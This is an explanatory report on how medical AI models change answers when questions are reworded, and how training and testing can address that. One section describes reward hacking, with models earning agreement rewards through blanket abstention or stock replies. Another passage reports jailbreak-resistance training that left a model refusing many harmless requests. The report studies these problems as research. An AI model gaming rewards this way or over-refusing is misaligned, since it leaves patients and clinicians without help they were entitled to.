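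In the PSF-Med paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared a "targeted" version, also adapted in layers 15 to 19, with a "full" version adapted in all 34 layers. They did not include a version adapted in layers 0 to 10. The flip rates in the table are the share of paraphrases that changed the model's answer.

| Version | US accuracy | US flips | Spain accuracy | Spain flips | Vietnam accuracy | Vietnam flips |
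|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3% | 6.7% | 59.0% | 13.1% | 57.2% | 12.7% |
| Targeted | 89.9% | 4.2% | 82.1% | 7.5% | 74.7% | 8.5% |
| Full | 84.3% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 10.3% | 53.5% | 5.8% |

The full version flipped less often than the original on all three sets, so a hospital that looked only at flip rates would have considered it an improvement. But it got 40.0% of the Spanish questions right, and guessing would get about half. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it memorised patterns in the text. The targeted version did better than the original on every measure.

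Sadanandan and Behzadan's entropy study used the same two sets of layers but 2,000 training examples, so its targeted version may not be the one trained on 500 pairs. On 861 Spanish questions, accuracy was 78.7% for the original, 91.4% for the targeted version and 66.2% for the full version. These figures differ greatly from the PSF-Med figures, but the three versions rank in the same order. The full version was also the worst calibrated. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 26.9 points on average, compared with 15.9 for the original and 11.1 for the targeted version.

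The targeted recipe is less dependable than these results suggest. When Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the training five times with different random seeds, accuracy on the Spanish X-rays ranged from 52% to 92%. The reported version, at 91.4%, was close to the best. On American X-rays, the targeted version was also less accurate than the original (80.6% against 84.7%), the reverse of the PSF-Med result. A hospital would need to test the exact version it plans to use, because good results from one training run are a poor guide to the next.

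### Rewarding answers that agree

The consistency loss works for yes/no answers because the model's probabilities are easy to compare. For free text, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a group of answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

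*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduced PS-GRPO, which applies this method to paraphrases. It generates *g* answers to each of *n* wordings and rewards each answer for its average similarity to the answers given to the other wordings. For answer *j* to wording *i*, the reward is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

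where *o* stands for an answer. The experiments used six wordings and four answers to each. Comparing every answer with all those from other wordings would take 480 comparisons per question, so the program compared each answer with a random three, for a total of 72.

A simplified example shows the risk. Suppose four paraphrases produce the answers A, A, A and B, and the reward is the share of the other three answers that match. Each A matches two of the three and earns 2/3, while B earns nothing. If training compares the four answers with each other, it makes A more likely even if B is correct. Adding 1 for a correct answer gives these rewards:

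| Reward | Each A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agreement plus accuracy, if A is correct | 5/3 | 0 |
| Agreement plus accuracy, if B is correct | 2/3 | 1 |

When B is correct, it now earns more than A, so training favours B. This works for any number of paraphrases, because the agreement rewards of two answers in the same group always differ by less than 1. But the right answer has to come up at least once. If all four answers are A and A is wrong, each earns 1 for agreement. None is above average, so training doesn't push the model towards a different answer. This training therefore doesn't correct consistently wrong answers, which a paraphrase check can't detect either.

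PS-GRPO can include an accuracy reward when the correct answers are known. The paper tested the options on Qwen2.5 3B, a small model that looked up documents to answer trivia questions. Before training, 42.0% of its answers matched the reference exactly.

| Training reward | Exactly correct | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
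| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding both accuracy and agreement worked best. Training on accuracy alone produced nearly as much agreement as training on agreement alone, so a developer who has correct answers should probably use them first.

The experiments also show how much instability comes from the search for documents. On the trivia questions, two wordings of the same question retrieved documents that overlapped by 32.5% on average. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B agreed 77.8% of the time when each wording retrieved its own documents, and 88.5% when all wordings used the same ones. After training with both rewards, these figures rose to 91.3% and 93.0%. The model had become less sensitive to differences in the documents, although the search had not changed. This would help a medical product whose search returns different studies for "womb cancer" and "uterine cancer".

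A medical version would need a better measure of similarity. PS-GRPO mostly used BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, so it would score "ibuprofen is safe" and "ibuprofen is not safe" as similar. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, gave about the same agreement and accuracy but used 37% more graphics-processor power.

The choice of measure matters even more in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) rewarded a model when its answers to two versions of a question had similar Shannon entropy. They calculated entropy from how often each symbol appears in the text, so "Take ibuprofen, not aspirin" and "Take aspirin, not ibuprofen", which contain exactly the same letters, would receive the maximum reward for consistency.

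Their results are also weak. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on questions about jobs and investments in which only the person's gender changed. For jobs, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The original gaps for jobs (p = 0.07) and investments (p = 0.16) were both small enough to be chance. In medicine, changing a patient's sex can change which diagnoses are likely and which drugs are safe, so it is not a paraphrase. A clinical model trained to ignore it could become more consistent but less accurate.

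### Training a model on its own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to a plain question when the user adds a misleading cue, such as a preference for a wrong option. The model's own answer to the plain question serves as the target, so the method needs neither a reward nor a list of correct answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models, mainly to stop them from agreeing with users' mistakes. A variant trains the model's internal activity on the altered question to match its activity on the plain one.

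Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, with little or no loss of accuracy on plain questions. With the variant, Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 64% of the time, up from about 49%. To reduce sensitivity to paraphrase, a developer could treat the original question as the plain version and its paraphrases as the altered ones.

The weakness is that the model's first answer becomes the target, so a model that wrongly rules out a pneumothorax when asked the original question will learn to do the same for every paraphrase. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, and in their safety experiments they used only examples where the original behaviour was good. A medical developer would similarly need to keep only questions the model had answered correctly, and would still need verified answers to identify them. *Consistency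 Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites more recent work showing that consistency training can also worsen unwanted behaviour a model already has.

Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way might also learn to ignore too much. "A friend told me this drug is useless" shouldn't change what the model says about the trial evidence, but "I had an ulcer last year" should change its advice about ibuprofen. The training data should therefore include pairs of similar questions with different correct answers, as well as paraphrases.

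### Training a model to state its confidence

Prompting a model to be careful about its confidence is easier than training it, but it doesn't work reliably. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several prompting strategies on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about medical images. None consistently improved calibration, and most ways of asking a model to state its confidence did no better than the plain prompt.

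Ordinary reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, *q*, with each answer and changed the reward to

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out to

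$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing its best answer and reporting its confidence accurately. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the model averages 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%.

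The reward for correctness is essential. With the squared penalty alone, the model could get the best possible score, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, while its best answer with an accurate confidence of 60% would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues note this danger in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several passages, some of which had been removed. After this training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46. That is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points would still often mislead a doctor.

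The trained model could also be highly confident in contradictory answers. Its confidence in answers that can't both be right should total no more than 100%, but on unfamiliar types of question the total was often higher. Damani and colleagues measured this by repeating the same question, and the same test would work with paraphrases. If a model answers yes with 80% confidence to one wording and no with 70% confidence to another, at least one figure is too high, even if the model is well calibrated on average.

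Other research bases the training target on a measure of uncertainty, not on correctness alone. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward based on calibrated entropy and compared this reward with the Brier reward. An entropy target could address instability better if the developer calculated it from answers to different wordings of the same question. The model would then learn to express doubt about questions whose answers change with the wording.

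Researchers have begun to train medical models to express confidence that matches their accuracy. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, taught a model to reason about medical images, then used GRPO with a reward that linked its confidence to whether its diagnosis was correct. They report that CARE had the highest accuracy and lowest calibration error of the methods they compared on three sets of questions. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to give a confidence score for a whole report or for each sentence. Sentence scores are more useful to a radiologist, who can recheck one doubtful finding without rereading the whole report. Both methods reward a match between confidence and correctness, so neither directly teaches a model to recognise that its answer depends on the wording.

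### Training a model to abstain

An early method trained a model to abstain when its own answers disagreed. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used Llama 3 8B, which is now old, and four question sets, one of them biomedical. For each training question, the model gave one standard answer and ten more at a temperature of 1. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers, a measure of how much they varied in meaning, was above a chosen threshold, the training target became "I don't know the answer." Otherwise it was the standard answer. Creating these targets required no correct answers, though choosing the best threshold required some.

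The method reduced hallucination by up to 30.1% for sentence-length answers and 8.7% for short ones, compared with two earlier ways of training models to abstain. It learned only from repeated answers to the same prompt, so it would miss disagreement that appears only when the question is reworded. A developer could fix this by calculating the entropy from answers to several paraphrases.

Teaching a model to abstain through reinforcement learning is harder than it looks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) reported inconclusive results and identified one likely reason. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, every answer, right or wrong, also incurs a penalty of 0.9, and abstaining earns 0. If the model samples two correct and two wrong answers, they earn 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 and −0.9. The training program then subtracts the average, −0.4, which leaves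 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These values would be the same without the penalty. The model can learn from the penalty only if some of its sampled responses are abstentions.

One possible remedy is to train the model on examples of abstention first, as Tjandra and colleagues did, so that it sometimes abstains when reinforcement learning begins. In the October study, letting the model generate answers and then deciding which to show worked better than reinforcement learning. But this approach was less useful on one set of questions when the researchers had calibrated it on another. The study tested only one family of models, on short questions in English.

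A model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers learns a fixed threshold for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that changing the penalty usually means retraining the model or choosing another. That is a serious drawback in medicine, where the right threshold depends on who is asking. The paper's method lets the developer set the required confidence without retraining.

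### Earning the reward without helping the user

Agreement rewards can encourage a model to abstain on everything. If "I can't tell" counts as an answer, four abstentions match perfectly and earn 1 each, more than any answer in the A, A, A, B example earns for agreement. Replying "It depends, please see a doctor" to every question would earn the same reward. An accuracy reward counters this, because four correct answers earn 2 each. Without correct answers to use, researchers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes training less likely to replace useful replies with stock phrases.

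For long answers, PS-GRPO used this penalty and rewarded only agreement. On one set of questions, agreement among Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and the share an AI judge rated correct rose from 74% to 78%. On another set, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per set, so neither change in accuracy means much.

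The paper also lists signs that a model has begun to give empty answers. Its answers become more alike in wording but worse in meaning or accuracy, and they may become shorter. Ordinary training on reference answers had this effect on the second set of questions, where word overlap between answers rose from 14.2% to 37.1% and judged accuracy fell from 61% to 22%. Testing on different data is another safeguard, because stock answers that suit one set of questions should fail on another. When models were trained with PS-GRPO on one of the two sets and tested on the other, their answers still agreed more often than the untrained model's, and their accuracy was the same or four points lower.

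Prabhune and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by also rewarding high entropy. This reward favours text with a more varied mix of symbols, which a model could produce without adding useful advice.

Training on examples of refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Their main method cut the success rate of these prompts to 5.7%, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The variant based on the model's internal activity let 38.1% of jailbreaks through and answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would help. Training a medical model to abstain calls for a similar mix, including questions that look difficult but that the model can answer.

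*CalibraRL* (2026) uses a training objective that encourages correct answers and appropriate abstentions, and discourages needless abstentions as well as errors. It measures confidence by the average probability of the words in a single response. This takes little compute but can't show whether another wording of the question would have produced a different answer.

The score used to choose a model should also penalise needless abstention. Tjandra and colleagues proposed the accuracy-engagement distance. For *D* questions, of which the model answers *C* correctly and *I* incorrectly, it is

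$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

A lower score is better, and zero means that every answer is correct. A model that answers all 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy scores 0.30, while one that answers only ten with the same accuracy scores 0.71. But the measure penalizes errors too lightly for most medical uses. A model that answers everything and is wrong 70% of the time scores 0.70, slightly better than one that always abstains.

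### Whether stability training removes a useful warning

Training a model to keep its answer when a question is reworded can make it look more reliable without making it right more often. The clearest evidence comes from MedGemma 4B's results on the 158 American questions. Before training, 23 answers flipped and 25 were wrong, so a paraphrase check could have caught as many as 23 of the errors, though the published totals don't show how many it would have caught. After training, only seven answers flipped, but 28 were wrong. At least 21 of those wrong answers stayed the same when the question was reworded, so the check could not have caught them.

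The entropy study provides the best evidence on the other side. On the 861 Spanish questions, training reduced the share of questions with a flip from 74% to 13% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 91.4%. Before training, the model flipped so often that a flip was a poor warning of error. Even if every wrong answer had flipped, about 71% of the flipped questions would have had a correct original answer. After training, the model's entropy could still serve as a warning, since it predicted both errors and the remaining flips well. But this training included correct answers, and results varied so widely between random seeds that it is hard to know how often the gain in accuracy would recur.

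Rewarding agreement alone may sometimes improve accuracy. PS-GRPO's agreement reward raised the share of exactly correct trivia answers from 42.0% to 51.5% without using any reference answers. The paper suggests that a correct answer is more likely than an invented one to recur across wordings and documents. That is plausible when a model is usually right, but the same reward reinforces an error that the model makes under most wordings.

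More than half of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent improvement also seems to come from giving answers in the expected form. After training with both rewards, its exact matches rose by 21 points, but the share of its answers containing the correct answer anywhere rose by only nine.

The PS-GRPO paper argues that being consistently wrong is better than being inconsistently wrong, because contradictory answers are less predictable. In medicine, being consistently wrong is often worse. A patient who asks twice and gets conflicting advice about ibuprofen has a reason to call a pharmacist, while one who gets the same wrong answer twice will probably trust it more.

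A developer can keep some of the warning that instability provides by testing the original model for it before training it away. The developer could then train the model to hedge or abstain on the questions whose answers changed, unless the new training has taught it to answer them correctly. A product could also keep the original model only for paraphrase checks, although a model that changes its answer on 74% of questions would flag far too many of them. None of these studies tested either approach.

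## How to test whether a system responds well

A flip rate measures how often a model's answers change with the wording, but not whether the finished system detects the change or reports it to the user. To test that, testers need questions with known answers, several wordings of each, and a record of both the model's underlying answer and the reply the user sees.

### Choosing and rewording the questions

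The questions should come from the people who will use the system. Exam questions have agreed answers, but experts write them, and patients rarely write like experts. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* collected prompts from doctors and tested them on seven models. Every model's performance varied substantially from prompt to prompt, although nobody had designed the prompts to make the models fail. The prompts were instructions for processing clinical text, so a product for patients would need its own sample of patients' questions.

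A random sample of real messages contains few emergencies. Testers can add more if they report them separately or weight them to match their share of real messages. They should also include some questions that lack a necessary fact, as MedAbstain does, so that asking for the fact or abstaining is sometimes the right response.

The next step is to write the paraphrases. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions. Each version made one kind of change, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with lay ones. Three entailment models compared every version with the original, and a version passed if at least two of them classified each text as entailing the other. This removed 224 of the 2,000 versions. Two model judges and a clinician then reviewed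 the remaining 1,776. The clinician, who could not see the judges' verdicts, rejected only 15.

The clinician reviewed only versions that had passed the entailment test, so the study can't show how many of the 224 were sound. If entailment models tend to reject unusual wording, the paraphrases that pass will be easier than real messages. Clinicians could check this by also reviewing a sample of the rejected versions.

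### Controls

**Repeating the identical prompt** shows how much of the change comes from sampling variation. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Between 76% and 99% of the replies were unique texts, depending on the model and question set, so a test that compared exact text would have marked most answers as unstable. But replies to the same question had an average similarity in meaning of 0.94 to 0.97. Replies this similar can still contradict each other, so testers also need to group them by clinical meaning.

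A test should repeat the original question as many times as it paraphrases it. Suppose a model changes its answer in 5% of runs, whatever the wording. With five paraphrases, the answer will change at least once on 23% of questions, while with a single repeat it will change on 5%. The difference comes entirely from having more chances to disagree, but it can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

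**Near-paraphrases with a different correct answer** identify models that ignore the question. One pair is "My two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5°C but seems fine. Can I wait until tomorrow?" and the same question about a two-year-old. The younger child needs urgent assessment, while the older one can often stay at home. A useful measure is the share of such pairs in which both answers are right. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero on this measure despite having a perfect flip rate.

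SAIL Lab's leaderboard uses a simpler safeguard. It leaves a question set out of a model's average if the model answers yes to more than 98% of the original questions in that set. A model that answers yes to 97% would still get credit for stability, but testing it with near-paraphrases would reveal its bias toward yes.

**Changing the image** catches models that answer from the question alone. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) removed the X-ray and asked each question again. LLaVA-Rad answered 82.6% of 732 Spanish questions correctly, and rephrasing changed its answer on only 1.5%. But 98.5% of its answers stayed the same both when the question was rephrased and when the X-ray was removed. Always answering yes would have been almost as accurate, since yes was correct for about 81% of the questions.

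The paper classifies each such answer as "Dangerous", which is too harsh for individual answers because even a perfect model's answer can stay the same by coincidence when the X-ray is removed, as with the grey-image test. *A small, MedGemma-faithful chest-X-ray model* (Sadanandan, 2026) describes reliance on the image as a property of the population of cases rather than of a single prediction. A fairer test is to ask the model the same question about two X-rays, only one of which shows the finding, and count how often it gets both right.

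**Testing on kinds of rewording left out of training** shows whether a model's consistency extends beyond the styles it was trained on. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* kept its training and test questions separate, but took the paraphrases for both from the same benchmark. Some of the drop in flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4% could therefore come from familiarity with that benchmark's style. A developer could train on synonym swaps and changes of sentence structure, then test on terse or casual questions. If flips fall only for the kinds of rewording used in training, the model has not become stable to rewording in general.

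### What a flip rate counts

A pair-level flip rate is the share of question-paraphrase pairs in which the two answers differ. A question-level flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, the pair-level rate for that question is 25% and the question-level rate is 100%.

If each paraphrase independently flips the answer with probability *f*, the chance that at least one of *k* paraphrases does so is

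$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If flips were independent, a pair-level rate of 13% would give a question-level rate of about 50% with five paraphrases and about 75% with ten. Real flips tend to cluster in the same questions, so the actual question-level rate is lower.

Alkaeed and colleagues use two measures that separate changes in the answer from changes in correctness. Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) is the share of a question's paraphrases that change the answer, averaged over all questions. Worst-case instability (WCI) considers only whether each answer is right. If *s* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for each question

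$$\text{WCI} = \max(s) - \min(s)$$

over the original and all its paraphrases. WCI is 1 if the model is right under some wordings and wrong under others, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't register a change from one wrong diagnosis to another.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same answers. In this invented example, A is always correct, and each row shows the answer to the original question followed by the answers to four paraphrases.

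| Answers | MVS | Any flip | WCI | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; A, A, A, A | 0% | No | 0 | Yes |
| A; A, A, A, B | 25% | Yes | 1 | No |
| B; B, B, B, B | 0% | No | 0 | No |
| B; B, B, B, C | 25% | Yes | 0 | No |
| **All four questions** | **12.5%** | **50%** | **25%** | **25%** |

Real results can look just as different depending on which accurate figure a developer reports. When Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, taking the majority answer across wordings lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. But the majority answer and the answer to the original wording received different grades on 21.8% of questions, and 39.8% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting grades.

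*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the EACL language-processing conference, sets a stricter standard. It puts each medical exam question into seven formats, including the original, one with no options, one in which the model must identify the three incorrect options, and one that replaces the right option with "None of the provided options". Its ReCon score is the share of questions on which a model's answers agree across all seven formats. Its ReAcc score is the share the model answers correctly in all seven, an all-or-nothing rule like the one in *Humanity's First Exam*.

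GPT-5-mini got about 90% right in the standard format, but its ReCon was about 63% and its ReAcc was 58%. ReAcc cannot exceed a model's accuracy in its hardest format, which was about 64% for GPT-5-mini, so most of the drop from 90% to 58% came from that one format. Only the version without options rewords the question itself, so these scores mainly measure sensitivity to exam format. A patient-facing product could apply the same two measures to paraphrases.

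### Why one model has flip rates of 13% and 74%

Papers and web pages from the same laboratory give very different flip rates for the standard MedGemma 4B on Spanish X-rays.

| Source | Questions | What the rate counts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSF-Med, April 2026 | Spanish part of the benchmark | Paraphrases | 13.1% |
| SAIL Lab leaderboard, August 2026 | 8,445 yes/no questions | Pairs | 13.4% |
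| *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* | 250, half with the answer yes | Probably pairs | 13.6% |
| PSF-Med, February 2026 | 14,750 in the Spanish part | Questions | 42.4% |
| Entropy study | 861 from a "flip bank" | Questions | 74% |
| *Consistent but Dangerous* | The same 861 | Questions | 81.7% |

The third row says "probably" because the same experiment gives a rate of 7.8% after training, which would be 19.5 of 250 questions.

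Much of the gap comes from counting by question instead of by pair. With five independent paraphrases per question, a pair-level rate of 13% becomes a question-level rate of about 50%. The February version of PSF-Med found 42.4%. The rest of the rise to 74% needs another explanation.

The choice of questions is a likely explanation. The 861 questions come from what Sadanandan and Behzadan call a flip bank, and they gave almost the same name to 158 cases they had picked because the answer flipped. The similar name suggests that they also chose the larger bank's questions for their unstable answers, but it doesn't prove this, since they describe that bank only as Spanish X-ray questions with about five paraphrases each.

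About a fifth of the paraphrases in the bank, or roughly one per question, reverse the question or change its type. The main flip count includes them, so a perfect model could have a high flip rate on this bank.

The two papers also handle uncertainty differently. PSF-Med excludes replies such as "possibly", while the entropy study always takes whichever of yes or no is more probable. Answers are most likely to flip when the model is uncertain, so including these cases would tend to raise the flip rate.

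Less visible settings may explain the difference between 74% and 81.7%. *Consistent but Dangerous* also reports an accuracy of 42.3% on these 861 questions, compared with 78.7% in the entropy study. The entropy study describes adjusting the brightness range of the 16-bit X-rays before converting them to the 8-bit images the model accepts. A different conversion in *Consistent but Dangerous* could have caused its low accuracy, though neither paper tests this.

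The 13% and 74% figures can therefore both be correct, but neither is a good estimate of how often a hospital's own users would see a flip. Anyone who publishes a flip rate should also report how many paraphrases they used per question, how they chose the questions, and how they treated hedged replies.

### Scoring the response as well as the flip

A system that warns a doctor its answer is unreliable does better than one that gives the same unstable answer with confidence. PSF-Med can't measure this difference, because Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded hedges and refusals from the analysis. They also excluded conditional replies such as "If you're asking about X, then yes", which may be the best way to answer an ambiguous question.

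Leaving these replies out can also make a model look more stable. Suppose a model flips on 15 of 100 pairs. If it starts answering "possibly" in ten of those 15, the test drops them and the flip rate falls from 15% to 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. The rate falls by the same amount whether the hedged answers help the user or merely avoid the question.

A better test records whether the underlying answer was stable, whether it was right, and how the system responded. In this table, "right" describes the model's answer to the user's own wording, before the system decided how to respond.

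| Underlying answer | Answers plainly | Hedges | Reports instability | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | **Good** | Adds needless doubt | Gives a false warning | Withholds a right answer |
| Stable and wrong | Bad | Better, if the user checks | False, though it may prompt a check | **Good** |
| Unstable and right | Right by luck | Acceptable | **Good** | Acceptable if someone can take over |
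| Unstable and wrong | Worst | Better, if the user checks | **Good** | **Good** |

Giving an answer without a caveat when it changes as the question is rephrased is not a success, even if the answer happens to be right, because the next user may word the question differently and get the wrong one. The worst result is giving a wrong answer of this kind without a caveat, because a paraphrase check could have warned the user. If a wrong answer stays the same across rephrasings, the system needs some other sign of error in order to abstain.

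Clarifying questions need a separate score, with credit only when the user's reply could change the advice.

Testers also need the system's logs to check that it tried the wordings it mentions. When the system abstains, they need the answer it withheld to tell whether that answer was an error or good advice.

### A worked scorecard

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and thorough testing shows that 150 have unstable answers. The system's own quick check catches 80% of these (120) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 850 (85). It flags 205 questions in total, 59% of them correctly.

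That percentage depends on how common instability is. If only 50 questions had unstable answers, the same check would raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its flags would be correct. A check that works well on one model may therefore raise mostly false flags on a more stable one.

Suppose also that 90 of the 150 unstable answers and 800 of the 850 stable ones are right, and that the check flags right and wrong answers at the same rate within each group. Then 152 of the 205 flagged answers are right and 53 are wrong. The table compares three ways of responding.

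| Outcome | Ignores flags | Abstains on every flag | Reports instability on every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no warning | 890 | 738 | 738 |
| Wrong, no warning | 110 | 57 | 57 |
| Right, with a report | 0 | 0 | 152 |
| Wrong, with a report | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Right, withheld | 0 | 152 | 0 |
| Wrong, withheld | 0 | 53 | 0 |

Abstaining and reporting both leave 57 wrong answers without a warning. Of these, 45 stay the same when the question is rephrased, so a better paraphrase check could catch at most 12 of them.

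The two systems differ in what users do after a flag. Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions allows a rough estimate, assuming that users who see a report do as well as the people who saw "I'm not sure, but…" and users who get no answer do as well as the people without AI. At those groups' accuracy rates, users would answer about 162 of the 205 flagged questions correctly with reports, 153 with abstention, and 152 with unhedged answers.

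Almost all of reporting's advantage over abstaining comes from the false flags. On the 120 correct flags, 88 users end up correct with reporting and 87 with abstaining. On the 85 false flags, abstaining withholds answers, nearly all of which were right. At the same rates, abstaining would do better overall only if fewer than about 58% of the flagged answers were right.

This estimate counts every error equally. If each of the 53 wrong answers came with an instability report, about 28 users would still be wrong, compared with 19 if the system had abstained. If those errors involve patients who stay at home with a heart attack, abstaining and sending them to a doctor could be safer. Kim and colleagues tested a general hedge and let people look things up, so a real instability report could have a different effect. A developer should measure that effect with real users before relying on these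 numbers.

### Mistakes by judges

Free-text answers usually need a model judge, and small judging errors can produce many false flips. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of yes/no answers at random. A stable question with five paraphrases has six answers to label, so the chance that at least one label is wrong is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 0.11$$

A perfectly stable model would therefore appear to flip on about 11% of questions. Giving the judge the same answers again would show how much of that 11% comes from random errors.

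Buskila measured the judge's reliability by having it score a subset of the replies five times. Reliability was 0.94 on general health questions but only 0.69 on questions about medication, where 1 means the repeated scores agree perfectly. A reliable judge can still repeat the same mistake, so clinicians are needed even when reliability is high.

In the ReMedQA study, people agreed with a model's matching of free-text answers to exam options in 95.5% of 300 cases. A second model decided whether answers that matched no option were still correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of those decisions and found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the remaining 12% wrong. Cocchieri and colleagues consider the effect on their results negligible because at most 10% of the answers in each dataset reached this step. But these unusual answers may matter most in a test of medical advice.

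*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a practical way to divide scoring between a model and people. GPT-5 scored each reply, then people reviewed every high-risk item, every disagreement and a fixed share of the routine cases. In a test of instability, clinicians should also review every change in answer that could affect urgent care, without knowing which system produced it.

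### How many questions a test needs

Paraphrases of one question don't provide as much information as the same number of separate questions, because a model that is unsure about a case may flip on several of them. With *m* paraphrases per question and a correlation of *ρ* between flips on the same question, the effective number of pairs is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

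Suppose the flip rate is 13% and the tester wants to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That takes about 1,090 independent pairs, or 218 questions with five paraphrases each. If results for paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 2,400 pairs, or 480 questions. Writing more paraphrases for the original 218 questions would never be enough, because they can't provide the equivalent of more than 218/0.3, or about 730, independent pairs.

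SAIL Lab's leaderboard calculates its intervals as if pairs were independent. Its hardest questions have about four pairs each, so a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same question would make the intervals about 40% wider. The intervals for Claude Opus 5's rates with thinking off (8.4%) and on (9.5%) would then clearly overlap. Comparing the two settings directly on each question would be a better test of the difference.

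A tester can avoid guessing the correlation by using a clustered bootstrap, as Buskila did. The program draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. GPT-4.1-nano gave 500 replies to one set of questions, but the set had only 50 questions, so the interval for its average score still ran from 0.66 to 0.80.

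Testers need a larger sample to detect dangerous flips because they are rare. If a test of 300 questions finds none, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a service that answers 100,000 questions a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous flips a day. Testers should therefore report both the total number of questions and the number that were high-risk.

### Retesting after updates

A result applies only to the version tested. Buskila notes that companies can change the models behind their services without notice, so a hospital should record the model version, settings and date of each test. It should test again whenever the supplier changes the model, the standing instructions or the documents that the system searches. The paraphrase writer and the judge can change too. To detect changes in the judge, testers can keep a set of old replies and rescore them, since any change in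 those scores must come from the judge.

Retesting after an update should compare results on individual questions as well as averages. Suppose the flip rate stays at 13%, but half of the questions that flip did not flip before. Clinicians who had learned where the old system was unreliable would then trust the new one on questions where its answers now flip. The cut-off for raising a flag also needs checking, because the new model may give higher or lower confidence scores for the same cases.

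Using a fixed set of questions makes versions of the system comparable, but developers may gradually tune the system to pass those questions. Each round of testing should therefore include some new questions and at least one kind of rewording that the developers have not seen.
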